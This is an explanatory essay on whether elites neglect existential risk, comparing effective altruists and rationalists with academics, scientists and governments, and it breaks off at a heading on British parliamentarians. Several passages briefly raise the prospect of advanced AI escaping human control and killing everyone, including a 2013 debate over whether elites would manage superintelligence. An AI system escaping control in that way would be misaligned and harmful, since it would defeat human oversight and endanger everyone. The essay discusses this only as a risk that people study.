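# Do intellectual and political elites neglect existential risk? How effective altruists compare with other elites

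## The claim, the counterclaim and the terms they use

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will die out, or that a catastrophe will permanently destroy most of its potential. The usual candidates are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts, extreme climate change and advanced AI that escapes human control. Since the early 2000s some philosophers, and more recently a few politicians, have complained that influential people give these dangers too little attention. Others reply that effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities described below, already discuss them at length. Some critics think these communities discuss them too much.

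All of these people can be partly right, because they are often talking about different groups, different dangers and different years.

### Existential risk and global catastrophic risk

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they threaten and how badly. A stolen car harms one person, who can recover from the loss. Genocide can destroy a whole people, but the rest of the world survives. A worldwide recession affects everyone, but economies recover. Bostrom reserved "existential" for harms that are both global and beyond recovery: those that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

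In 2013 Bostrom changed the definition to the one ÓhÉigeartaigh cites in *Extinction of the human species* (2025). Extinction now had to be "premature", and the potential at stake became potential for "desirable future development". The second change makes a value judgement explicit. A worldwide dictatorship that lasts forever could count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, but only to someone who already has a view about which futures are worth having. Critics of the field argue in *Democratising Risk* that such definitions hide moral assumptions that do not represent what people more widely want. Extinction is easier to agree on, and ÓhÉigeartaigh mostly discusses what could kill everyone.

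Global catastrophic risk, the looser term, covers death or serious harm to a large share of humanity, whether or not humanity recovers. There is no agreement on how large the share must be. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports one proposed threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people today.

A nuclear war between India and Pakistan illustrates the difference. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites modelling in which smoke from burning cities dims the sun, harvests fail and more than 2 billion people could die. A rival team expects much less smoke and a milder outcome. Even the worse result would leave most of humanity alive. Bostrom used such a war as an example of a disaster that is not existential, because it would not permanently thwart humanity's potential.

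Specialists disagree about which label to use. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation on existential risk* (2014), Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run that grant-making organisation, said that he was interested in global catastrophic risks and thought he was right to be. Measuring attention by searching for the phrase "existential risk" will miss people like Karnofsky and most career arms-control diplomats.

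### Effective altruists, rationalists and longtermists

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and argument to choose the ways of helping others that do the most good. In its best-known parable, from a 1972 article, the philosopher Peter Singer argues that someone who would wade into a pond to save a drowning child should also be willing to give money to save a distant one. *Lessons of effective altruism* recounts how two Oxford graduate students in philosophy, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, began by asking which global poverty charities achieve the most for the money, and founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income. The movement got its name in 2011, when MacAskill and others founded the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to the Daily Herald. Most of the politicians and philosophers in this dispute take their numbers from *The Precipice*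 (2020), Ord's book on existential risk.

The rationalist community consists of the readers and writers who gathered around LessWrong, a forum Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and related blogs. They write about how to reason well under uncertainty. They also write a great deal about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Yudkowsky was writing about superintelligence before he founded the forum. The rationalist and effective altruist communities share many members. *Fear And Loathing At Effective Altruism Global 2017* (2017) is a report from an EA conference by Scott Alexander, the author of the rationalist blog Slate Star Codex, who has also defended the movement against its critics. But an effective altruist who campaigns for caged hens may never read LessWrong, and many rationalists have no particular interest in charity.

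Longtermism is the view that effects on the very long-term future are a leading moral priority. Much of the case for it rests on arithmetic. Bostrom has estimated that the future could hold 10^52 lives of a hundred years each if people learn to travel between solar systems and emulate brains on computers, a figure Alexander discusses in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015). If the estimate has a one percent chance of being right, the expected number of lives is still 10^50. Lowering the risk of extinction by one part in a trillion trillion would then be worth 10^26 lives, about 10^16 times the number of people now alive. Many people distrust any conclusion that depends on such numbers, but they can reject the calculation and still want to prevent extinction because it would kill everyone now alive.

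### What the claim of neglect says

Bostrom complained in 2002 that scholars neglected existential risk, finding it "surprising how little systematic work has been done", and later backed this up with a count of academic papers. He suggested that they neglected it partly because the gravest risks came from technologies people had only begun to understand, the subject was speculative and crossed disciplines, and thinking about it was depressing.

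Singer made the complaint about governments in *Will humans survive the next 100 years?* (2024), a column published in the Bangkok Post. In May 2024 he had attended a conference in Montenegro on existential threats and other disasters, and helped draft its closing appeal. The signatories charged that governments do not treat the risks to human survival with "anything like the seriousness or urgency that they deserve". They cited two of Ord's figures: a one in six chance that humanity dies out within a century, and world spending on reducing that risk of less than 0.001 percent of global output, or roughly a billion dollars a year. Singer, Rakić and colleagues (2025) repeated the appeal in *Preventing Existential Risks and Other Disasters*, which introduced papers from the conference.

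Two Australian politicians have said much the same of their own profession. Gareth Evans, foreign minister from 1988 to 1996, wrote in a 2022 review, *Meeting the challenge of Global Extinction*, that "certainly most politicians" spend little time or emotional energy on whether human life will still exist in a hundred years. He added that since the end of the Cold War it had been hard to rouse policymakers anywhere about nuclear annihilation, and harder still to alarm more than a handful of enthusiasts about AI.

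Andrew Leigh, a former economics professor who entered parliament in 2010 and is now an assistant minister, wrote the book under review. He told the podcast Mindscape in 2022 that catastrophic risk had not been a large concern of his when he was elected. His account of his colleagues is more specific than Evans's. He says the political establishment takes up single risks sporadically and rarely considers catastrophic risk as a whole. He cites asteroids as a danger that politicians have handled fairly well and across party lines, and climate change as an example of the opposite. In a May 2026 interview with Ryk Goddard on ABC Radio (2026), he said of human extinction, "We don't talk about it very much in politics".

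Evans and Leigh's testimony is useful because they have first-hand knowledge of parliaments. But it is the impression of two men from one party in one country, and one of them was reviewing the other's book.

These writers also make different claims. Evans and Leigh mostly claim that elites *say* little about existential risk, which a researcher could check by counting speeches, articles and books. Ord's spending figure supports the claim that elites *do* little, which requires evidence on budgets, laws and careers. Singer's phrase "that they deserve" is part of a stronger claim, that elites do *less than they should*. Counting words or dollars can't establish that claim without a standard for how much would be enough, and people disagree about what that standard should be.

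One of these claims can be true when another is false. Few politicians ever mention asteroids, yet ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that surveys have tracked 95 percent of those more than a kilometre across. The chance that one of these large asteroids hits the Earth in the coming century is about 1 in 120,000. If a government spent very little on them, its engagement would be low, but it might not be neglectful, since very little may be about right.

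Governments can also fail to act for reasons other than inattention. In *Welcome to the Titanic*, the political scientist Paul 't Hart (2021) points out that officials who prepare for an unlikely disaster risk being accused of wasting money on hypotheticals, as happened with the Y2K computer bug, while those who do not prepare are blamed if it happens. Leigh gives economic reasons in *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury. Prevention costs money now, most of the people who would benefit are unborn and cannot vote, and each country can hope that others will pay. These are good reasons to expect governments to do too little, but they do not establish how far short any government falls.

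### What the counterclaim refutes

The counterclaim is that effective altruists and rationalists already engage heavily with existential risk. Their own surveys, conferences and grants are evidence of how much they engage, but the first question is what follows if the counterclaim is true.

One active community would be enough to refute the claim that nobody discusses existential risk. People do make that claim in casual argument, but none of the writers above goes so far. They could hardly do so, since a famous philosopher, a former foreign minister and a serving assistant minister are themselves influential people discussing the subject in public.

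In the claim that the intellectual elite neglects existential risk, "intellectual elite" means the leading academics, scientists, authors and commentators whose writing or research has unusual influence on what educated people think. The behaviour of effective altruists is evidence about this group only to the extent that they belong to it. Some clearly do, such as Ord and MacAskill, Oxford-trained philosophers whose books an assistant treasury minister cites in a public lecture. A programmer who reads LessWrong in the evenings and gives a tenth of her salary to charity does not, however much she worries about pandemics, and neither do most people in either community.

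Counting effective altruists as members of the intellectual elite would not settle the matter, because the result also depends on how many of them there are. Suppose, for illustration, that they make up 2 percent of that elite and all write about extinction, while 5 percent of the other members do. The share for the whole elite is then 6.9 percent, which a critic could still call low. The counterclaim gets stronger if attention is weighted by influence, since a few widely read authors may shape opinion more than hundreds of specialists, but this requires measuring influence.

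Both sides risk settling the question by how they define the elite. Elites will seem engaged with existential risk if people are counted as elite *because* they wrote a celebrated book on human extinction, and will seem to neglect it if everyone with ties to effective altruism, including Singer, is set aside as a special case. A fair test has to choose the list of elites on grounds unrelated to existential risk before examining what they have said and done about it.

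The counterclaim barely concerns the political elite (legislators, ministers, heads of government, senior officials and their close advisers), except where effective altruists hold such posts or advise those who do. A parliament might never debate pandemics even if there were a thousand forum posts about them.

### The complaint that effective altruists overdo it

In the summer of 2015 Dylan Matthews, then a journalist at Vox and a sympathetic observer of effective altruism, attended the movement's conference on Google's campus in Mountain View, California. He wrote in *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015) that he had come away worried. The "most hyped event", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015), was a panel on AI risk with Bostrom, Elon Musk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and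 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Matthews argued that a movement which began with global poverty was drifting towards the interests of its own members, many of them white men in the technology industry. He wrote that "the computer science majors have convinced each other" that computer science research was the best way to save the world.

Effective altruists answered quickly. In *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, Ryan Carey found faults in the article's facts and background research. Several others conceded in *Effective altruism is a big tent* that the movement should take the criticism seriously, but replied that challenging conventional wisdom had always been part of its purpose.

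Matthews has since changed his mind. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (April 2026), he says it is extremely obvious that he was wrong to dismiss the people who took AI seriously. He does not say, however, that he should have adopted their exact estimates of the danger. He is also no longer neutral, since he now works for the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk. Most usefully, he explains how he went wrong. He had assumed that if AI were such a big deal, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would have been responding to it, so he took the silence of these elites as evidence that there was little to worry about.

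Singer had a different worry. In *The Hinge of History* (2021), he wrote that focusing on extinction can make present problems seem almost insignificant and almost any means of improving the odds of survival seem justified. He wanted people to prefer ways of reducing the risk that also help those alive now. Three years later, he helped draft the appeal to governments. The two positions are compatible, because a small movement can give a subject too much attention while governments give it too little. Matthews's report supports the factual half of the counterclaim, since his complaint that effective altruists were obsessed with AI risk implies that they were paying it a lot of attention.

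### Who counts, which risks count, and when

Even among academics, neglect of existential risk varies by discipline. Leigh says in the lecture that extinction has long been the domain of philosophers, while his fellow economists have "largely neglected" it. A sample of elites with many philosophers would therefore look more engaged than one with many economists.

The choice of which risks to count may matter more. Climate change is hard to classify. In a 2024 column, Singer observes that it would not be an existential risk if the worst warming left Antarctica and the far north habitable, yet he goes on to describe an appeal that lists it among the threats to human survival. Leigh hesitated too, and included it only after reading the economist Martin Weitzman on the small chance of a rise of ten degrees. If climate change counts, political elites have discussed an existential risk for decades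 and negotiated treaties about it, so the claim that they say little is very hard to defend. The claim looks much stronger, at least for the years before 2023, if the list excludes climate change and puts AI and engineered pandemics at the top.

Attention has also shifted from nuclear war towards AI. Leigh remembers agreeing with a schoolmate in the 1980s, in about fourth grade, that nuclear war would destroy the world before they finished high school. According to Evans, that fear faded from politics after the Cold War, although the weapons remained. In March 2022 Evans wrote that AI alarmed only a handful of people. That was out of date by 2023, when many leading technologists signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

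## What scholars and public intellectuals have written about human extinction

Eminent scientists were writing about human extinction more than half a century before the term "effective altruism" existed. In 1945, before the first atomic test, Robert Oppenheimer, who led the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, ordered a study of whether the explosion might start a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), suggests that the resulting report may be the first quantitative assessment of human extinction risk.

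### The nuclear scientists

Physicists soon dismissed the danger of a burning atmosphere, but many who had worked on the bomb kept worrying about what governments would do with it. A group in Chicago founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, whose first issue came out four months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In 1947 its cover carried the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for a human-made catastrophe. Beard and Bronson (2023) recount in *A Brief History of Existential Risk* that the hands began at seven minutes to midnight. The editor moved them to three minutes after the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and to two in 1953, after both superpowers had exploded hydrogen bombs.

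*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) deals with extinction more directly. The philosopher Bertrand Russell drafted it, and Albert Einstein signed it shortly before he died. Russell expected a war with hydrogen bombs to obliterate London, New York and Moscow, but he called this one of the "minor disasters", because the world might recover within a few centuries. He was more afraid of radioactive fallout, which could spread so widely that such a war "might quite possibly put an end to the human race", and he reported that the experts who knew most were the gloomiest. Bostrom drew the same distinction between recoverable and unrecoverable disasters in 2002.

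Nine of the eleven signatories had won Nobel Prizes, and the launch made news around the world, according to McMaster University's *I am gladly willing to sign your excellent statement*, so they belonged to the intellectual elite by any definition. They were already complaining that the public, and "even many men in positions of authority", had not realised what a nuclear war would involve.

The manifesto led to the Pugwash Conferences, which from 1957 gave scientists on both sides of the Cold War a way to communicate. Participants did background work for the treaties on nuclear testing, nuclear proliferation and biological weapons. Russell, the best-known campaigner on the subject, also helped to found the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and later the Committee of 100, which practised civil disobedience. He found it hard to hold attention even during the Cold War, and explained that the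 press was getting used to the Campaign's activities and beginning to doubt their news value.

People known for other causes also raised the threat of human extinction. In *Silent Spring* (1962), the biologist Rachel Carson called the poisoning of the environment the central problem of the age, alongside the possible extinction of mankind by nuclear war. In his last speech, in Memphis in April 1968, Martin Luther King said the choice was now "nonviolence or nonexistence".

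In October 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan warned of a new danger from nuclear war in Parade, a magazine that came with American Sunday newspapers. If smoke darkened the sky after such a war, he wrote, there seemed to be "a real possibility of the extinction of the human species". He published the article before his paper with four colleagues on this "nuclear winter" came out in the journal Science. Other scientists objected to the publicity and to the crudeness of the models. Beard and Bronson credit Sagan's campaign with helping to inspire a Soviet pause in nuclear tests in 1985, and they quote the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev calling Sagan a major influence on ending proliferation. They may overstate its effect, since Bronson was running the Bulletin when she co-wrote this history and leaders have many reasons to disarm.

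Bostrom questions how much of this was about extinction. He concedes that many peace activists spoke of an Armageddon that could end all human life, but thinks they might have worried just as much if someone had guaranteed that a few people would survive. That seems likely for most of them, since a war that killed a billion people would be reason enough to protest. His argument is less convincing about Russell, who distinguished extinction from a war with survivors and based his appeal on extinction. It doesn't apply to the science writer Isaac Asimov, whose *A Choice of Catastrophes* was, according to Beard and Bronson, the first non-fiction book to classify the whole range of possible existential catastrophes.

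### Was there a lull after the Cold War?

In 1991 the Bulletin set its Clock at 17 minutes to midnight, the furthest from midnight it has ever been. This fits Evans's memory that nuclear fear faded from politics in these years. But the Clock shows how much danger the Bulletin's experts see, not how much attention people pay to it. If people worried less because the danger had shrunk, they were not neglecting it.

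Other dangers got more attention in the 1990s. Governments signed the United Nations climate convention in 1992, and the philosopher John Leslie published a book on human extinction, *The End of the World*, in 1996. At the end of the decade, two teams of physicists assessed whether a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory might create a "strangelet". This hypothetical particle could convert all the matter it touched until the Earth had shrunk to a ball about 100 metres across. The Brookhaven team put the chance at no more than 1 in 500,000 a year, and a team from the European laboratory CERN at no more than 1 in 500 million.

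So there was probably a lull in writing about nuclear war, but probably not about other risks. Searches for the modern terms cannot settle this, because Bostrom introduced "existential risk" only in 2002 and "global catastrophic risk" came into use around 2008.

In *Our Final Century* (2003), Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving to 2100. He explained in an interview, Vision's *Our Fragile Future*, that he meant a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, and that he thought it unlikely that everyone would die. He said the end of the Cold War had reduced the chance of an all-out nuclear exchange, but only for the time being. His newer worry was that biotechnology would give ordinary people a destructive power that only the leaders of nuclear states had held. "Just one such loner could be one too many," he wrote in *A planet on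 the brink of oblivion* (2003).

In *We Are In Denial About Catastrophic Risks* (2013), Rees argued that people in rich countries worry too much about plane crashes and carcinogens in food, and too little about disasters that have not happened yet but could devastate the world.

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and legal scholar, made the same complaint at greater length. His *Catastrophe* (2004) has a chapter on why so little was being done. He concentrated on asteroids, a strangelet accident, climate change and bioterrorism, and set aside superintelligent machines because he thought they would need decades of further science. He blamed the neglect partly on psychological and cultural obstacles to thinking clearly about these risks, and partly on his own profession. In the chapter *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, he wrote that the law and the social sciences were contributing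 little, apart from the economists who worked on global warming.

In *The Big One*, a review of Posner's book in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, Parson (2007) called the book "a mess of facts and ideas" and found that Posner had applied his cost-benefit method thinly and unevenly. Yet separate arguments about each of the four risks persuaded Parson that they all deserved more thought and effort. His agreement carries some weight because he was critical of the book, though neither he nor Posner had measured how much attention the risks were getting.

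The success of these books is weak evidence against their claim that the subject is neglected. Rees and Posner were among the most prominent scholars, and The New York Review of Books discussed *Catastrophe* alongside Jared Diamond's book on how societies collapse. Specialists still felt neglected. In 2008 Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, invited experts to its *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference* to increase academic interest in what it called a "neglected area".

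### Dung beetles and human extinction

The best-known evidence of neglect is a bar chart in Bostrom's 2013 paper. In August 2012 he searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for papers on dung beetles, Star Trek, zinc oxalate and human extinction, and found the fewest on human extinction. His colleague Anders Sandberg later wrote that there were more academic papers on dung beetles than on "the fate of H. sapiens", and the journalist Kelsey Piper quoted him in Vox.

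Aaron Gertler, an effective altruist, then checked the claim in *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?* (2019). He used Google Scholar because he did not want to register for Scopus, and found a similar result for 2012. He then searched for work published since 2018, gradually widening the search, to see whether effective altruism had helped research on extinction catch up.

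| Search, publications since 2018 | Results | Beetle results per extinction result |
|---|---|---|
| "Dung beetle" or "dung beetles" | 1,830 | |
| "Human extinction" | 449 | 4.1 |
| The same, plus "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" | 940 | 1.9 |
| The same, plus asteroid detection, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts that could harm people | 1,180 | 1.6 |

Google Scholar also lists works that it has found only as citations in other works. When Gertler excluded these, the number of beetle results fell to 1,080 while the number from the widest extinction search hardly changed, so extinction had more results. He then read a sample of the results. The beetle papers were all about beetles, but many of the extinction papers were irrelevant, including physics papers that matched the gamma-ray search terms. After he discounted the irrelevant papers, there were again more on beetles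 than on extinction.

Two other search experiments had the same problem. Searching for "catastrophic risk" without "global" almost closed the gap, but insurers use that phrase for hurricanes and droughts. Adding "mass extinction" more than doubled the extinction count, but nearly all the added papers were about natural history.

The comparison is uneven because anyone who writes about dung beetles has to name them, whereas a virologist whose work makes a deadly pandemic less likely may never write the words "human extinction". In a note to the sentence that introduces the chart, Bostrom acknowledges that a great deal of academic literature bears on individual existential risks, and says that scholarship on existential risk as such is rare. Sandberg's version of the comparison leaves out this acknowledgement.

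Few academics in the 2010s wrote about extinction as a subject in its own right, and this narrower claim holds up in Gertler's test. Gertler suggests this may be partly because the subject is hard to contribute to, with few classes and few lists of open questions. Bostrom's similar explanation is that the largest risks do not suit "plug-and-play" research methods. Neither the chart nor the recheck covers work outside universities. Gertler guesses that governments and others there spend far more money and time on human extinction than on dung beetles.

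### Counting the field

Jehn, a researcher at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), has since made a much more careful count with Engler and other colleagues. For *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025), they searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work, for "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" in titles, abstracts and, where available, full texts. They found 3,437 documents in July 2024.

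The researchers sorted the documents by subject using bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar when they cite the same references. A shared reference counts for less if many other documents cite it too, so two papers do not look closely related just because both cite Bostrom. Software then grouped the documents into clusters. The researchers read titles and abstracts and discarded clusters on other subjects, such as the "existential risk" that an illness poses to a patient. About half of the documents had dropped out earlier because their references hardly overlapped with the rest. The researchers checked those by hand and found some relevant ones, including many books.

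They ended with 1,105 documents in ten clusters:

- foundational texts
- artificial intelligence
- climate change
- governance
- pandemics
- transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome human limits
- global resilience and food security
- risk management and mitigation
- reasoning and risk
- emerging biotechnologies

AI accounts for about a quarter of each year's publications, and climate change is a close second. In 2013 Bostrom worried that new research money would go mostly to minor risks that established disciplines could study with familiar methods, at the expense of superintelligence. Judging by these figures, superintelligence has not been crowded out.

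The literature grew from around 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Some of these mention the terms only in passing, but Jehn and colleagues report the same trend in a separate database whose entries researchers have checked by hand. The one clear dip came in 2020, though scientific publishing as a whole did not fall that year. New work on pandemics rose, while every other cluster shrank or stood still. The team attributes the dip to researchers turning to COVID-19, either in their papers or in work outside academia.

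The growth in papers doesn't imply growing agreement, since several articles in the AI cluster are by scholars who think the danger is overstated or that biotechnology and nuclear weapons are more worrying. These articles still count as engagement. It is less clear that the pandemic cluster does, because most scholars in it use "existential risk" loosely to mean something very bad, rather than in Bostrom's sense.

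A small circle of specialists could also produce much of this growth without the rest of academia noticing, and that is roughly what has happened in parts of the field. A few authors wrote most of the documents in the foundational and food-security clusters, while the other clusters have a wider range of authors. The two most prolific authors in the whole collection are Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and David Denkenberger of ALLFED. Around 60 percent of publications come from the United States and Britain. About three quarters of the authors are men, according to software that infers gender from first names, and none of the ten most prolific is a woman.

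How large the field looks depends heavily on the database. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations disaster-risk office and the International Science Council, counted publications up to 2024. They found 455 documents for "existential risk" and 131 for "global catastrophic risk" in Scopus, and 244 and 76 in Web of Science. Even if no document appears under both terms, the OpenAlex total is nearly six times the Scopus total and more than ten times the Web of Science total. Much of the gap probably arises because the OpenAlex search covers full texts, so it counts every article that uses the phrase even once. The field is small by any of these counts, and it is geographically narrow. Sundaram and Mani found that about 1 percent of publications came from Africa.

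### What a search for the field's own words leaves out

The ten clusters are an incomplete guide to what scholars study, because none is about nuclear war, the danger that occupied Russell and Sagan. Scientists have studied it continuously since 1945. They had their own journals and vocabulary long before anyone coined "global catastrophic risk", and most of them see no need to use the newer term. Jehn and colleagues say so, and give as an example a study that simulated the world's food supply after a nuclear war. Their dataset omits Jehn's own paper on growing seaweed to feed survivors of such a war, because it uses neither of the phrases the review searched for.

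An earlier list suggests how much difference this makes. For *The 25 researchers who have published the largest number of academic articles* (2023), Jehn counted papers in a database. Software suggests papers for the database, and people then judge whether each one is relevant. Alan Robock and Owen Toon, atmospheric scientists known for their work on nuclear winter, came ninth and tenth. This list also has faults. One reader objected that such counts mostly reflect how research is formatted and tagged, and another noticed that Jess Whittlestone, a well-known researcher on AI policy, was absent. The database held only one of her papers.

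Economics has a similar blind spot. The British government's Stern Review on climate change (2006) valued the welfare of future people slightly less than that of people now alive because future people might not exist. It assumed a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year, which Bostrom converts to 9.5 percent over a century. One of the most widely discussed works of economics of its decade therefore contained a strikingly high estimate of extinction risk, but a search for the field's terms would miss it. The review shows that economists were aware of the idea, but it doesn't refute Leigh's charge that they have largely neglected extinction, because it used the number to set a discount rate and did not investigate where the danger came from.

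Jehn and colleagues note other gaps, including in research on extreme climate change and on wars between great powers. They were most surprised that very little research on ecological collapse was in the collection, because the topic has a large literature of its own.

Much technical writing on AI safety never reaches an academic journal either. It appears on websites such as the AI Alignment Forum, and Sundaram and Mani add that some of it circulates only as shared Google documents. Including the omitted research on nuclear war would make academics in general look more engaged, but including the forum posts on AI would mostly add work by people already in effective altruist or rationalist circles.

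### Statements and signatures

Most public intellectuals will never write a paper on extinction, but many have signed a statement about it. The meaning of a signature depends on what the signer agreed to. According to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, Bertrand Russell wanted a politically balanced list of signatories for the Russell-Einstein Manifesto and drafted the text to be acceptable on both sides of the Iron Curtain. Signatories who disagreed with a phrase could say so in a footnote, as the geneticist Hermann Muller did to specify that the "general reduction of armaments" should be a balanced one.

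In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research made modern AI possible, signed it. So did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and people from outside the field such as Bill Gates and the environmental writer Bill McKibben.

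The sentence gives no probability of extinction and proposes no policy, so people who put the chance at one in a thousand and people who put it at one in two could both sign it. The signatures are still evidence of belief, because the signers were willing to say in public that AI belongs in the same class as nuclear war, a comparison Posner had not thought worth pursuing in 2004. They are much weaker evidence of how many people in any elite agree with the signers, because the list does not show who refused or whom the organisers never asked.

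The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, goes further than the 2023 statement. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Hinton and Bengio signed again, along with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon. The company heads who had signed in 2023 did not join them. Agreeing that the risk was a priority had committed them to little, but a ban would have stopped work that their companies were doing.

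The later statement, though, is harder to interpret as evidence of concern about extinction, because its preamble lists worries ranging from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to "even potential human extinction". Bannon and Rice may have signed for different reasons, and someone who cared only about jobs could have signed.

Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI, according to Newsweek's *Pope Leo's Lent warning cites landmark AI teaching* (November 2026). An encyclical is a formal letter of papal teaching, and choosing a subject for the first one means passing over many others, so the choice is a stronger sign of priority than a name on a list. The encyclical is good evidence that a religious leader with a vast audience takes AI seriously. It is weaker evidence that he is concerned about existential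 risk, because protecting the human person is a much wider aim than preventing extinction.

The Center for AI Safety organised the most recent of these statements in November 2026, declaring that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". Its signers accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the physicist Max Tegmark and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). In *AISN #86* (November 2026), the organisers reported more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

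Some of the signers are safety researchers and others are accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster. People who disagree about whether AI could kill everyone can still agree that a company's conduct does not match its warnings. Pinker had written a chapter on existential threats eight years earlier, in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), and argued that fears of AI taking over were misplaced. That chapter shows much more clearly than his signature whether he has engaged with human extinction and what he thinks of it.

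## What legislators and governments say about existential risk

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser asked whether the world's elites would handle the creation of advanced AI "just fine", without the special efforts that Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought necessary. By elites he meant the people who make the big decisions, mainly in governments and companies. In a follow-up post, *Elites and AI* (2013), he answered "probably not". At the time he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. The institute had an interest in that answer because it exists to make such special efforts, but Muehlhauser also set out a case against it.

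He called this case an argument for hope, and credited its basic structure to the researcher Carl Shulman. It has three premises:

1. AI will give visible warning before it becomes dangerous.
2. If elites can see the warning, they will take safety measures.
3. Those measures will be enough.

Muehlhauser offered some support for each. Progress in vision, speech and games had mostly been smooth, and new ideas in AI often take years to refine. Governments had dealt with the risk from asteroids and spent large sums on addressing climate change. Leaders who cannot judge the science can follow simple rules, such as listening to Nobel laureates. Early AI systems might also help make later ones safe.

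This did not reassure him much. He put the chance that AI would arrive without visible signals at more than 10 percent. He thought elites often fail to act even after plenty of warning, and listed the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War among the issues they had handled badly. He also expected their safety measures to fall short.

Jonah Sinick, who had worked for the charity evaluator GiveWell, was more hopeful. Only two nuclear weapons had ever destroyed cities, although more than 10,000 existed, which was a better record than he would have predicted. He argued that people in power had a reason to prevent AI from killing everyone even if they cared nothing for the far future, because they would die too. Since politicians also have advisers who listen to scientists, he expected the necessary change of outlook to come "organically", well before human-level AI was imminent.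 Other readers doubted that elites deserved much credit for the nuclear record. One pointed out that fairly junior people had helped to prevent a war, including Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 treated a warning of American missiles as a false alarm.

Muehlhauser also collected predictions from other people, warning that they did not represent any particular group. The cryptographer Wei Dai expected mainstream elites to make a "last-minute scramble" to slow AI down, probably too late to matter. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought it would become fairly clear, perhaps years in advance, that human-level AI was coming, and that governments would then worry more about safety.

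The economist James Miller feared that the American and Chinese militaries would race to build AI even if both knew that haste could destroy the world, because each would fear that the other might win. But Anna Salamon, a colleague of Muehlhauser's, told a philosopher who expected people to make a mess of AI that they have a strong incentive to solve the problem together, because nobody profits if AI gets out of control and kills everyone.

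### From the United Nations to Bletchley Park

Before 2021, international organisations rarely discussed human extinction except in connection with nuclear war. In *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers* (2020), the New Zealand-based researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson reported finding only 97 mentions of existential risks in the United Nations' digital library, a very large archive. Of these, 67 were about nuclear war, and the other 30 were about all other dangers or existential risk as a category.

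Boyd and Wilson concluded that the UN was paying too little attention to existential risk, but their count shows only that the UN said little about it. Like the counts of academic papers, the count can miss relevant work, because diplomats can negotiate about biological weapons for years without calling them a threat to human survival.

In September 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, UN Secretary-General António Guterres addressed existential risk as a whole in his report *Our Common Agenda*. He proposed a regular report on global risks and an emergency platform that would bring governments together in a crisis. A Secretary-General can only make proposals, so the report did not oblige any government to act.

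The US Congress went further in December 2022, when it passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, sponsored by Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat. The act defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. It requires the Department of Homeland Security to assess such dangers over the next 30 years and plan for the survival of the civilian population. The department commissioned the research organisation RAND, whose *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) covers nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, AI, asteroids and supervolcanoes. RAND judged that the overall risk had grown in recent years and would probably keep growing over the next decade.

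This law is hard to classify for anyone who measures engagement by counting speeches. It deals with catastrophic risk as a whole, which Leigh says politicians rarely consider. Yet Congress passed it inside the annual defence bill, so hundreds of members could vote for it without mentioning extinction. It requires officials to study and plan, but does little directly to make any catastrophe less likely.

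AI became a subject for heads of government in November 2023, when the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union declared that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration does not mention extinction, though Sunak had mentioned it in a speech a week earlier.

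### What British parliamentarians know and sign

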